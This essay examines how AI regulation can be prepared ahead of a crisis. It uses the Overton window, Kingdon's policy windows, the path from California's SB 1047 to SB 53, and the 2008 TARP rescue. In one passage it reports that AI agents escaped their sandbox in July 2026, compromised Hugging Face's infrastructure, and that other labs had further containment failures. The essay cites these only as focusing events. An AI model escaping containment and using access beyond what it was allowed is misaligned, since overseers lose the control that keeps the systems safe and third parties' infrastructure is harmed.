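# Preparing AI policy before disruption: the Overton window and the case for and against early regulatory options

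## Political acceptability and the timing of AI rules

Pre-positioning means preparing a policy before the event that would make it politically possible. A think tank can publish a proposal that no legislature would pass this year. A government can draft a bill for a crisis that has not happened yet, hire specialists, or enact a law that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. This matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems change within months, while a major law can take years to write and pass. A government that starts drafting on the day of a shock may finish long after the damage is done, or may adopt whatever proposal is available. Critics answer that early rules can block useful technology, lock mistakes into law, or give an advantage to less democratic states.

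The argument draws on a few ideas that are older than modern AI. Two of them share the word "window", and people often confuse them.

### The Overton window

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without losing office. Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s to help the center raise money. His colleague Joseph Lehman explained in On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy* that donors struggled to see what a think tank achieves without a vote in the legislature. Overton called the idea a "window of political possibility", and his colleagues named it after him after he died in 2003.

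The model orders every possible policy on an issue from the least government intervention to the most. At any moment, according to Lehman (2009), only a group of neighboring policies, the window, is politically acceptable. Russell (2006), the center's first article on the subject for general readers, attributes these limits to elections, because politicians who stray too far from what voters accept risk losing. Most therefore stay inside the window even when they privately think a policy outside it would be better. Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s a politician there could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling but could not seriously propose charter schools. As residents learned how charter schools worked elsewhere, supporting them became politically safe. A shift in the window also closes options at its other edge, and in Michigan it became risky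 to call for new limits on home schooling.

In this account, politicians mostly identify where the window is, and other people move it. Lehman calls a politician who moves it "a rare and special case". Policy change normally follows political change, which follows social change. A politician who votes outside the window too soon is either an exceptional leader or about to face a very hard campaign. The Mackinac Center (2025) gives drunk driving as an example. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a crash killed her daughter, and the campaign took decades to produce the tough penalties that all 50 US states now have.

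Popular usage differs greatly from this. The television host Rachel Maddow once described the window as something activists move by proposing extreme positions, so that slightly less extreme ones look moderate. Lehman objects that the window only describes how ideas and policies change and is "not a negotiating technique". Whether extreme proposals make milder ones acceptable is a separate, empirical question.

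The Overton window is useful as vocabulary, but it doesn't predict much. The model began as an explanation for donors, and it gives observers no way to locate the window's edge until someone crosses it and suffers politically. *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes the center's website as defining the window by what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election", and politicians can be wrong about voters. Credit for policy changes is also hard to assign. Laura Marsh of the New Republic told On the Media that Michigan privatized prisons and expanded school choice after Overton had argued for both, but that it would be "kind of absurd" to say he had achieved this by himself.

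### Kingdon's policy window

A policy window is a short period in which a major policy change can pass, often after a shock or an election. The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government and published his account in 1984. He rejected the tidy picture in which officials spot a problem, staff work out the options and leaders pick the best one. He described three streams instead, which run more or less independently:

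- The problem stream holds the conditions that people want government to fix. Officials could attend to a very long list of these and take up only a few.
- The policy stream holds the proposals that researchers, congressional staff, budget offices and interest groups pass around and revise.
- The politics stream holds election results, the balance of parties, the pressure of interest groups and the "national mood", meaning what officials take the public to want.

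Major policy change becomes possible when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and favorable politics coincide. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write in *Multiple streams analysis* that many of these windows of opportunity open, but most close before anyone uses them.

The theoretical case for pre-positioning is that the streams move at different speeds. Attention to a problem can jump within days, but a workable proposal for major change usually takes far longer. It has to go through what Kingdon called "softening", in which other specialists question it until it looks technically feasible, fits their values, has a tolerable cost, and stands some chance of acceptance by the public and elected officials. Anyone who begins this work after attention arrives will probably finish after it has left. So, in Kingdon's words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at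 hand". Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists, which they admit is partly counter-intuitive. If so, a finished proposal can help to open the policy window.

The push often comes from a focusing event, a sudden, visible, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Kingdon coined the phrase and used it loosely. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out a stricter definition that Thomas Birkland, a co-author, proposed in 1997. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must cause harm or reveal possible harm to an identifiable place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand whether a disaster will have political force. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke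 a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but many disasters lead to no comparable change.

Even a well-prepared proposal can reach the agenda and then fail to be adopted. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that splits Kingdon's window into an agenda window, in which a problem and a proposal come together, and a decision window, in which the proposal has to survive vetoes, bargaining and the balance of power between parties.

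In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms but not his definitions. As a result, the framework is better at explaining why a law passed than at predicting the next one.

### A range and a moment

The Overton window is the range of politically acceptable ideas, whereas a policy window is a moment when there is enough urgency to pass something. Suppose a rule would require developers to hold a license before they train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The rule could stay inside the Overton window for ten years, with decent polling and no electoral danger to its supporters, and never pass because nothing makes it urgent. If an accident opened a policy window while licensing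 still looked too radical to vote for, Congress would pass something else.

The Overton window and Kingdon's policy window overlap. Public acceptability is one of the tests in Kingdon's softening process, and his national mood, like the Overton window, consists of what politicians believe about voters. A large enough shock can move both windows at once. Lehman's example, reported by the Mackinac Center, is the COVID panic, which he thinks violently shifted the range of policies that society would accept. But a campaign can do well at moving the Overton window and fail completely at preparing for a policy window, or the reverse, because the first requires persuading the public, usually over years, while the second requires drafting text and knowing the right officials.

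### Too early, too late

Neither kind of window shows when a government *should* act. On timing, most writers start with David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. His dilemma, from a 1980 book, is that society can easily steer a young technology but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite this passage far more often than they read the rest of the book. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later, which is close to what economists call option value.

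*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control, checks it against some forty years of experience, and finds it real but far from absolute. Nuclear power was Collingridge's strongest case, yet the article counts it as a success of risk management, even after Chernobyl. Engineers could build in layers of redundancy, and the danger was concentrated in a small number of facilities run by competent organizations. Societies have had more trouble with risks that work through newly discovered mechanisms, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to the technology, and capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI arguably fits all three categories. But as with nuclear power, relatively few organizations can build the most advanced systems, so regulators at least know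 which organizations to watch.

The pacing problem, the lag of law behind technology, is different from Collingridge's dilemma, although writers often conflate them. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) credits a 2011 statement of the problem to the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who wrote of successive waves of technical change washing over societies. The Technology Liberation Front (2018) attributes the lag partly to citizens who quickly absorb new tools and soon expect better ones, and to a government that has become less able to adapt. A legislature that could pass a law in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it might not yet know what rules to write.

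Some lag between technology and law is normal, and the American Academy of Actuaries reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that is inordinate and unreasonable. Marchant's example, in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), is nanotechnology. Fifteen years earlier, he had been in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern the field, yet the United States still had no law specific to it. But he names no harm that such a law would have prevented. A piece in The Dispatch argues that with AI there is value in waiting to see where problems arise, and that a government that rewrites its rules for every innovation may get them wrong. Marchant also thinks that legislatures often enact binding law prematurely. He prefers "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes and private standards that no court directly enforces.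 However, he and a colleague examined 634 such programs for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

Chesterman (2023) says the question for AI is when to regulate rather than whether. That is probably true, but it makes regulation sound like something that happens all at once.

### Four grades of early action

"Acting early" covers things as different as an essay and a criminal statute. It helps to sort them into four grades:

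1. Publish a proposal and argue for it in public. This binds nobody and works mainly on the Overton window.
2. Draft the proposal and build support among officials. The product is statutory text, a cost estimate and some people in government willing to sponsor it, which is what Kingdon's policy stream needs.
3. Build regulatory capacity: the staff, information, legal powers and working systems that a government needs in order to regulate competently.
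4. Pass a law. The law may bind at once, or it may stay dormant until a trigger, a measurable condition that the legislature wrote down in advance, brings it into force.

Most objections to early regulation apply to only some of the options. The objection that lawmakers will misjudge a technology they don't yet understand is strongest against a law that binds immediately. It is weaker against a dormant law, which binds only once a trigger is met, although legislators can choose a bad trigger and companies may change their plans in anticipation. It hardly applies to a published proposal, which its sponsors can quickly withdraw. The worry about losing ground to less democratic states applies only when rules burden domestic developers, and a draft held in reserve does not. Proposals and drafts can still alert opponents early or become outdated as the technology changes.

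Much of the public argument over AI regulation overlooks the difference between passing binding rules and preparing for them. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes two familiar camps. One wants "permissionless innovation", with government limited to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. The other wants heavy restrictions on frontier models until developers prove them safe. They disagree mostly about binding law, so someone could side with the first camp on that and still favor public proposals, drafting and capacity building. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) take roughly this position. They recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's abilities, and warn that if this work starts only once the risks are unmistakable, the time for a proportionate response will probably have passed.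 Critics could still object that staff and legal powers cost money, and that an agency with powers may look for reasons to use them, but these objections require different evidence from the claim that regulation blocks innovation.

### Two kinds of disruption

Early AI policy may address mass job loss or dangerous failures and misuse of AI systems. These problems need largely different remedies, such as income support and retraining for a laid-off translator and safety testing for a system that could attack computer networks. The law firm Wiggin makes a similar division in its summary of the International AI Safety Report, which classes labor market effects as systemic risks, separate from misuse and malfunction.

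The two would also come to politicians' attention in different ways. Dangerous failures tend to happen on identifiable dates. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late August, according to LawAI (2026), Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had announced serious containment failures of their own. Incidents like these come fairly close to meeting Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event.

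Job loss is more likely to show up gradually in statistics. In their work on pandemics, DeLeo and colleagues distinguish sudden disasters from problems that become known slowly as indicators accumulate, but they find no clear boundary between the two. The 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic worsened so fast that they reached the policy agenda much as a sudden disaster would. Mass layoffs within a few months might do the same, but the same losses spread over ten years might never get everyone's attention at once.

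Public discussion of slow job loss may help put it on Congress's agenda. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that social media attention to AI shifted that agenda when the public was discussing AI's economic effects, but not when it was discussing ethics. Dangerous failures fit neither category well, so the study is a poor guide to how Congress would respond to them.

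## How an early proposal changes what is acceptable

The case for publishing a proposal early depends on whether doing so changes what politicians can later support. It might do this in at least four ways. People may get used to the idea. They may discover that others privately agree with them. A milder version may look reasonable by comparison. And a politician may feel safer backing something that other people have already defended in public. The evidence for these four effects differs a lot, though campaigners tend to treat them as one process called "shifting the Overton window". Most of the evidence comes from experiments on climate, immigration and animal rights rather than AI.

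### Getting used to an idea

Fang and Innocenti (2023), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, showed short videos to 2,688 American adults in August 2022. One group watched a video on how a carbon tax works when the government returns the revenue to everyone in equal payments. A second group learned from a video that 69% of Americans supported efforts to make the country carbon neutral by 2050. A third group watched both videos, and a control group watched an unrelated one. Support for the tax was 63% in the control group and about 5 percentage points higher among people who had seen at least one climate video.

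Four to six months later, the researchers surveyed most of the same people again, disguising the link to the first survey. The gap in support had mostly disappeared, largely because support in the control group had risen. The videos seem to have persuaded people who would have changed their minds anyway.

Strong opposition, by contrast, was still about 5 points lower among people who had seen both videos than in the other groups, a fall of roughly a quarter. Most of the change came from Independents and Republicans. Many of them didn't remember taking part in the first survey, so Fang and Innocenti suspect something like a mere exposure effect, in which people mind something less because they have encountered it before. If the Overton window depends on which votes would lose politicians their seats, reducing strong opposition may matter more than gaining a few weak supporters.

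This is only one experiment, and only the combination of videos had the lasting effect. Viewers also donated no more than the control group to an organization campaigning for carbon taxes. A clear explanation from neutral researchers is a much more favorable introduction than most policies get, since opponents usually offer their own explanations.

### Finding out what others think

People who believe their opinion is unpopular often keep quiet, which makes the opinion look rarer than it is. News of how many people actually hold it can then quickly change how people behave in public, even if no one changes their mind.

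Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, tested this on 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Hillary Clinton had won the county in 2016 and Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area, so they could truthfully tell half the participants that Clinton had won locally and the other half that Trump had. They then offered everyone a small payment for authorizing a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organization. They promised some participants anonymity and gave others reason to think their neighbors would see their decision.

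Among participants who heard that Clinton had won, 30% donated in private but only 20% in public. Among those who heard that Trump had won, 31% donated in private and 33% in public. News of Trump's win barely changed private donations, but it removed the embarrassment of donating publicly. It also raised participants' average estimate of the share of local voters who held anti-immigrant views from 43% to 50%. In a second experiment, 1,830 Democrats divided $2 between themselves and an earlier donor. They were more generous to people who had donated publicly in a Trump area, presumably because they could attribute the donation to social pressure.

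This is the most convincing of the experiments on acceptability, but it concerns an election result rather than a proposal. An election result shows people what many of their neighbors chose, while a think tank paper shows only what a few people at the think tank believe. A proposal probably has this effect only if it comes with a poll, a long list of signatures or a respectable number of votes. Some people must also already agree with it privately. The same mechanism can make bad ideas more acceptable, as the choice of charity in Pittsburgh shows.

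### Looking moderate by comparison

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It might help the moderates by making them look sensible, or damage them by association. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested which happens. Participants read about one activist group, whose goals and methods the researchers varied separately, and then about a second, moderate group whose description was always the same.

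In the animal rights version, with 1,116 participants, the first group either held peaceful marches, or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat trucks. Average support for the moderate group was 5.01 on a seven-point scale after the peaceful version and 5.25 after the radical one. In a preregistered climate version with 1,656 participants, support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations.

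Only the first group's methods affected support for the moderates. Giving that group a radical goal, such as ending all fossil fuel use within a year, had no effect. A published proposal sets out a goal but involves no radical methods, so on this evidence, a call to ban frontier AI outright would not make a licensing bill more popular. Some survey experiments on policies themselves found the opposite, though. When researchers added an extreme option to the debate, respondents saw the moderate option on the same side as more centrist, and support for it rose. The tactic that Rachel Maddow described may therefore work to some extent, but the evidence for it is much weaker than its popularity suggests.

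Later work on radical flanks has been mixed:

- *Distance matters.* In *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, a radical flank helped moderate climate activists only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from it.
- *One replication failed.* Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found that a violent flank raised support for moderates in a British campus dispute (485 participants), but in a study of American anti-fracking protests (455 participants) the flank only lost support for itself. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the first study with 127 Americans and got an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, against 0.50 in the original. His sample was large enough to cast doubt on the original figure. It was far too small to test an effect of 0.14, which would take roughly 1,600 people.
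- *Real coverage gives short-lived effects.* Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. In the weeks when newspapers wrote more about the road-blocking group Last Generation, articles became friendlier to the moderate Fridays for Future. So did comments at left-leaning outlets, while comments at right-leaning outlets became more hostile. The gains did not show up over longer periods.

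Radical tactics hurt the groups that use them. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. In the animal rights experiment by Simpson and colleagues, the group that used radical methods lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Anyone who takes the radical role in AI policy should expect to damage their own reputation while helping someone else's bill.

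AI safety already has a small radical flank. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist from the group Stop AI. Stop AI and the more moderate PauseAI issued statements condemning violence. If the Austrian result also applies to AI safety, PauseAI's statement was tactically sensible as well as decent.

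### Cover for politicians

Politicians have good reason to let other people propose extreme policies first. *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens' Preferences* reports preregistered experiments in which 2,006 Americans and 1,999 Israelis judged hypothetical candidates whose features varied at random. Extreme positions or an extreme style reduced support for a candidate by 16 percentage points on average, and participants penalized extreme candidates in their own party as well as in the other one.

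PauseAI reports that at its conference in the European Parliament, a member of the Parliament said she agreed with the group but could not act without public support. PauseAI raises money to build that support, but the account is believable. Backing from an expert panel or an unexpected ally might make the position look less extreme. When a company proposes new policy, as OpenAI did with its economic proposals in 2026, it is harder to portray a legislator who backs something similar as hostile to industry.

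The experiments measure the penalty for taking an extreme position, but they don't show that someone else's proposal reduces it. The most useful evidence on that question for AI comes from California.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, as did some prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that it could give the public false comfort because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

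Newsom also asked three academics and policy experts for advice on what to do instead. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly criticized SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, published as a draft in March 2025 and in final form in June. It endorses no particular bill, but its principles favor making developers publish more about their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, giving legal protection to outside evaluators, and setting up a system for reporting harmful incidents.

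Wiener had begun 2025 with a much smaller bill, SB 53, which covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, after the final report, he added requirements for transparency and incident reporting. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for companies above $500 million in yearly revenue |
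| Safety plan | Write it, follow it, publish a redacted copy | Write it, follow it, publish it |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

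There is a decent case that SB 1047, though defeated, made SB 53 possible. Wiener reused several parts of the first bill, and Newsom formed the expert group because he needed an answer to the question his veto had left open. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm approval after amendments, endorsed SB 53. SB 1047 also gave people a stricter bill to compare SB 53 with. By the time Bommasani and colleagues finished their report, legislators in Illinois and New York were considering similar ideas, in bills with published safety protocols and annual outside audits.

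Newsom had complained that SB 1047 singled out the largest models, but he then signed a law that uses the same computing threshold. The new law imposed lighter duties, and he also now had a report from experts he had chosen, which accepts thresholds as imperfect but often necessary. The report appears to have given him political cover for accepting the threshold.

The main rival explanation is that the companies had changed. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading developers promised governments they would publish safety frameworks, and by the summer of 2025 most had done so. A law requiring companies to publish what they already publish is easy to accept, whether or not SB 1047 came first. Wiener might also have been able to pass a modest transparency bill in 2024 if he had started with one, in which case SB 1047 delayed such a law in California by about a year.

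On balance, SB 1047 probably helped bring about SB 53. If Newsom hadn't vetoed SB 1047, he would have had little reason to commission the report that SB 53 drew on. But this is weak evidence that publishing a proposal is enough to help. SB 1047 was a serious attempt at a binding law, with a sponsor, finished text and majorities in both chambers. Newsom had to give a public reason for rejecting it, whereas nobody would have had to respond to an essay with the same content.

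The sequence also doesn't show that public opinion had been the obstacle. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters polled wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. SB 1047 had a shutdown requirement and SB 53 does not, so even a provision that polls very well can be the first one dropped. However, supporting an off switch in a survey takes no effort, and voters may not care enough to punish anyone for leaving it out.

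### Open letters, polls and the problem of cause

Two public appeals were purer examples of early proposals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major lab paused. In October 2025 the institute organized a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The leading companies kept training more capable models after this statement as well.

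The first letter asked for a six-month pause and the second appeal for an open-ended prohibition, yet the second attracted a politically broader group. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The first letter may have made such views safer to express, but it is equally possible that two and a half years of rapid progress in AI had alarmed more people.

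Polls also make it hard to separate the effect of advocacy from other causes. AP-NORC found in October 2026 that 64% of US adults, including majorities in both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll reported by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Years of advocacy may have contributed to these results, but so may that summer's widely reported AI incidents, many people's own use of the technology, and the predictions they had heard about their jobs.

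The timing of some polls rules out certain explanations for public concern about AI. The AI Policy Institute interviewed voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and majorities in both parties already preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. Interviews with 2,000 US adults for Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) ended on October 5, 2025, more than two weeks before the superintelligence statement came out. The Future of Life Institute reported from that survey that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe, and the statement can't have caused that result. Concern was also common in 2023, when a survey of 1,500 Californians cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

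In the experiments, even watching the carbon tax videos produced only a small and mostly temporary increase in support. An open letter that most voters never read is unlikely to have done more by itself.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that many policymakers have become more open to acting and that other companies have come to accept positions Anthropic had advocated for several years. He has an obvious interest in that account. In the same passage he discusses the cyber risks of Mythos-class models, including Anthropic's own, and those risks could explain the new openness just as well as the years of advocacy.

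### The price of going early

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shares many of the advocates' worries, but his essay "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult" (Clark, 2025, in *Import AI 410*) describes how early advocacy can go wrong. By "eschatological" he means policy work driven by the belief that badly managed AI could literally end the world. He writes that people who hold this belief often "don't recognize how completely crazy they sound".

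He imagines a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a land war in Europe, possible inflation and a looming clash between the US and China. Then an earnest young person with a PhD explains that something like a god will arrive within two years. To respond, the policymaker has to take staff off other work and consult experts who contradict each other. Every policy makes somebody angry. Export controls hurt a large industry, a new institute takes money from other causes, and voluntary commitments invite the charge that companies have captured the government. Legislation uses up political capital and gives opponents a record to attack. If the policymaker does all of it anyway, the advocate returns to say that these were the minimum steps needed to gain time.

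Clark is sympathetic to both characters and offers no data. But the ending points to a real danger that officials will conclude that no concession will satisfy the people asking. A specific, limited proposal avoids this, and it doesn't require the official to accept a theory about the end of the world. It may also work better with the public. The Effective Altruism Forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a randomized trial by the Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults. Of the AI harms that participants read about, human extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100.

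Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that early, detailed policy ideas for superintelligence were easy to misinterpret, took up too much of the outside world's attention, and mostly turned out not to apply. He would rather improve the political conditions under which governments will make decisions about AI. His objection is fair for detailed rules about systems nobody has seen, but it applies less to simpler measures such as whistleblower protection, which was carried over from SB 1047 into SB 53 and doesn't depend on knowing what the next model will look like.

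Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* makes a related objection about honesty. It accepts arguing for unpopular ideas but strongly objects to backing unsound, extreme ones in the hope of making something else look moderate. The radical flank experiments give this moral objection some practical support, because if extreme goals don't reliably help moderates, an advocate who backs them loses credibility and may gain nothing.

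Early warnings may lead people to dismiss later ones if no disaster follows. The 2023 letter is a test of this. Developers went on to train systems far more powerful than GPT-4 and civilization did not collapse, which opponents of regulation can point out whenever someone issues a new warning. Yet polls from 2026 show no sign that the public has stopped listening. The absence of a disaster also doesn't refute the signatories, who asked for time to manage a risk and did not predict a disaster by any particular date. Officials may be more likely than voters to discount new warnings, because they attended the meetings about earlier ones, and opinion polls would not detect this.

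Partisan sorting would do more lasting damage. If one party adopts a proposal early, voters in the other may reject it for that reason alone, and the proposal will still be associated with that party when a crisis comes. The hostile comments at right-leaning German outlets suggest how this can start. The experiments are more reassuring. Party identification made no difference to the results of Simpson and colleagues, and the lasting fall in opposition to a carbon tax came mainly from people who weren't Democrats. By the autumn of 2026, the American public had not split along party lines over AI, at least on the question of speed. This is a reason to find sponsors in both parties early, while that is still fairly easy.

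Parts of the AI industry have already organized against regulation. In August 2025, investors and executives including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on elections. State bills like Wiener's had shown the industry what regulation might look like and given it time to prepare. Defenders of early action can reply that any serious attempt to bind these companies would eventually have provoked the same response, and that it is better to learn opponents' arguments before a crisis than during one. That reply works for a bill that is close to passing, but it is less persuasive for a proposal with no sponsor and no prospect of a vote, which can alarm an industry years before the proposal has any allies in government.

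## How prepared proposals become law in a crisis

The usual argument for preparing a policy that nobody will pass today comes from the economist Milton Friedman. In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, quoted in Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023), he complained of a "tyranny of the status quo" and wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change. He argued that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around", so people like him should develop alternatives and keep them available until the politically impossible became inevitable.

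Friedman wanted smaller government, but anyone can use his advice. Pluralistic's *Ideas Lying Around* (2023) calls him a monster and a crank but concedes that he "wasn't wrong about this".

He was making two independent claims. The first, that only a crisis produces real change, is too strong, as the cases below show. The second, that available ideas shape the response to a crisis, has better support, though "available" can mean anything from a finished bill to a list of options in a memo.

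### From shock to law

A prepared proposal usually has to get through six steps:

1. A shock occurs.
2. Somebody frames it. A bank failure can look like one firm's bad luck or like a threat to every payroll in the country, and the choice affects which remedies seem reasonable.
3. Authority concentrates. A few officials decide which options everyone else will consider, and people who would normally block them hesitate.
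4. Those officials search for a proposal they can use, mostly among their own staff and people they already trust.
5. Legislators bargain. They add conditions, money and oversight, or they vote the whole thing down.
6. The window closes. Attention moves on, opponents regroup, and a proposal that hasn't passed by then probably won't.

Preparation helps most at the fourth step, but it can also help with framing and bargaining if the people who prepared the proposal have thought about how to explain it and whose votes they need.

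### The bank rescue and the three-page text

The usual example is the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion fund that the US Congress created in October 2008 to rescue the banks. According to gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, its terms rested largely on a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* says only that an earlier Treasury plan "formed the bones" of the program. This milder claim is about right, but the popular version in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* conflates two documents.

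The older document, known as the "break the glass" plan, was a memo by Neel Kashkari, who later ran TARP, and Phillip Swagel, the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy. In Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018), Kashkari recalls former Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan telling the Treasury in January 2008 that the country might be facing a one-in-100-year event. Swagel (2009) describes more than a dozen drafts in March and April, after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. The memo outlined a $500 billion fund that could be used in four ways: to buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages. It was ten pages long, according to a CNBC report reposted by the blog alfredkewl (2013), and warned that buying the assets would not by itself help homeowners.

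The three-page text was a separate document, a request for legislation that the Treasury sent to Congress on September 20, 2008, five days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. A timeline in Swagel's paper places the drafting after Lehman's failure, so the legal text was only a few days old, although the options were about six months old.

The Treasury had no chance of getting the fund from Congress in the spring, so it did not ask. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), an account by three of the people who designed the rescue, adds that if the Treasury had asked for emergency powers and Congress had refused, the request might itself have set off the collapse. Some policies are dangerous to propose in public before they are needed, so officials can only prepare them quietly.

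Even as the financial system was failing, the three-page proposal still faced veto points in Congress. It would have put the Treasury secretary's decisions beyond review by any court, which caused an uproar, and Swagel now regards its sparseness as a communications mistake. Congress wrote a much longer bill, with limits on executive pay, a new inspector general and a congressional oversight panel. The House still rejected it on September 29, by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 fell almost 9% that day, and on October 3 the House passed an amended bill by 263 to 171. The final law kept the core of the request, which was $700 billion and broad authority to buy assets.

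Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, then switched from the plan to buy mortgage securities to buying stakes in banks. There were more than 20,000 different securities to price, and Jester and colleagues write that even small test auctions would probably have had to wait until December. Buying stakes in banks was one of the four options in the memo, but Swagel says the terms went from "not far past the starting line" to finished in four days. The law permitted the switch because it let the secretary buy any financial instrument he judged necessary for stability.

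Swagel denies that this was a bait and switch. He writes that Paulson meant to buy assets, and that a plan opponents could call nationalization would have got no House Republican votes. That may well be true, but the country got a different policy from the one Congress debated. The broad legal power proved more useful than any of the plans, and it also left Congress with less say over the result.

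So preparation had given the Treasury options, but very little that was ready to use. The Treasury had also focused on the wrong parts of the financial system. In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*, Paulson recalls warning President Bush in 2006 that a crisis was due. He talked about derivatives and hedge funds but never mentioned mortgages. The scenario exercises that followed never focused on overnight lending and money market funds, where much of the panic later broke out. Paulson still values the exercises because they taught the agencies to work together. He is defending his own record, but the claim is plausible, since working relationships are often more useful than a detailed plan in a crisis nobody predicted.

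The law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, is a better example of a prepared law from the same year. The Bush administration had wanted stronger powers over the companies for years, and the House had passed a bill in 2007, so much of the drafting and some of the bargaining had happened before investors lost confidence in the companies in July 2008. On July 13, Paulson asked for those powers and for authority to put public money into the companies. The bill became law on July 30, and the government took control of both companies on September 7.

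A fast-moving bill will carry bad prepared ideas along with good ones. The same act also created Hope for Homeowners, a refinancing program that the Congressional Budget Office expected to help 400,000 households. Swagel says the Treasury expected it to help almost none. Bush signed the bill anyway to get the powers over Fannie and Freddie, and by the middle of 2009 the program had refinanced very few loans.

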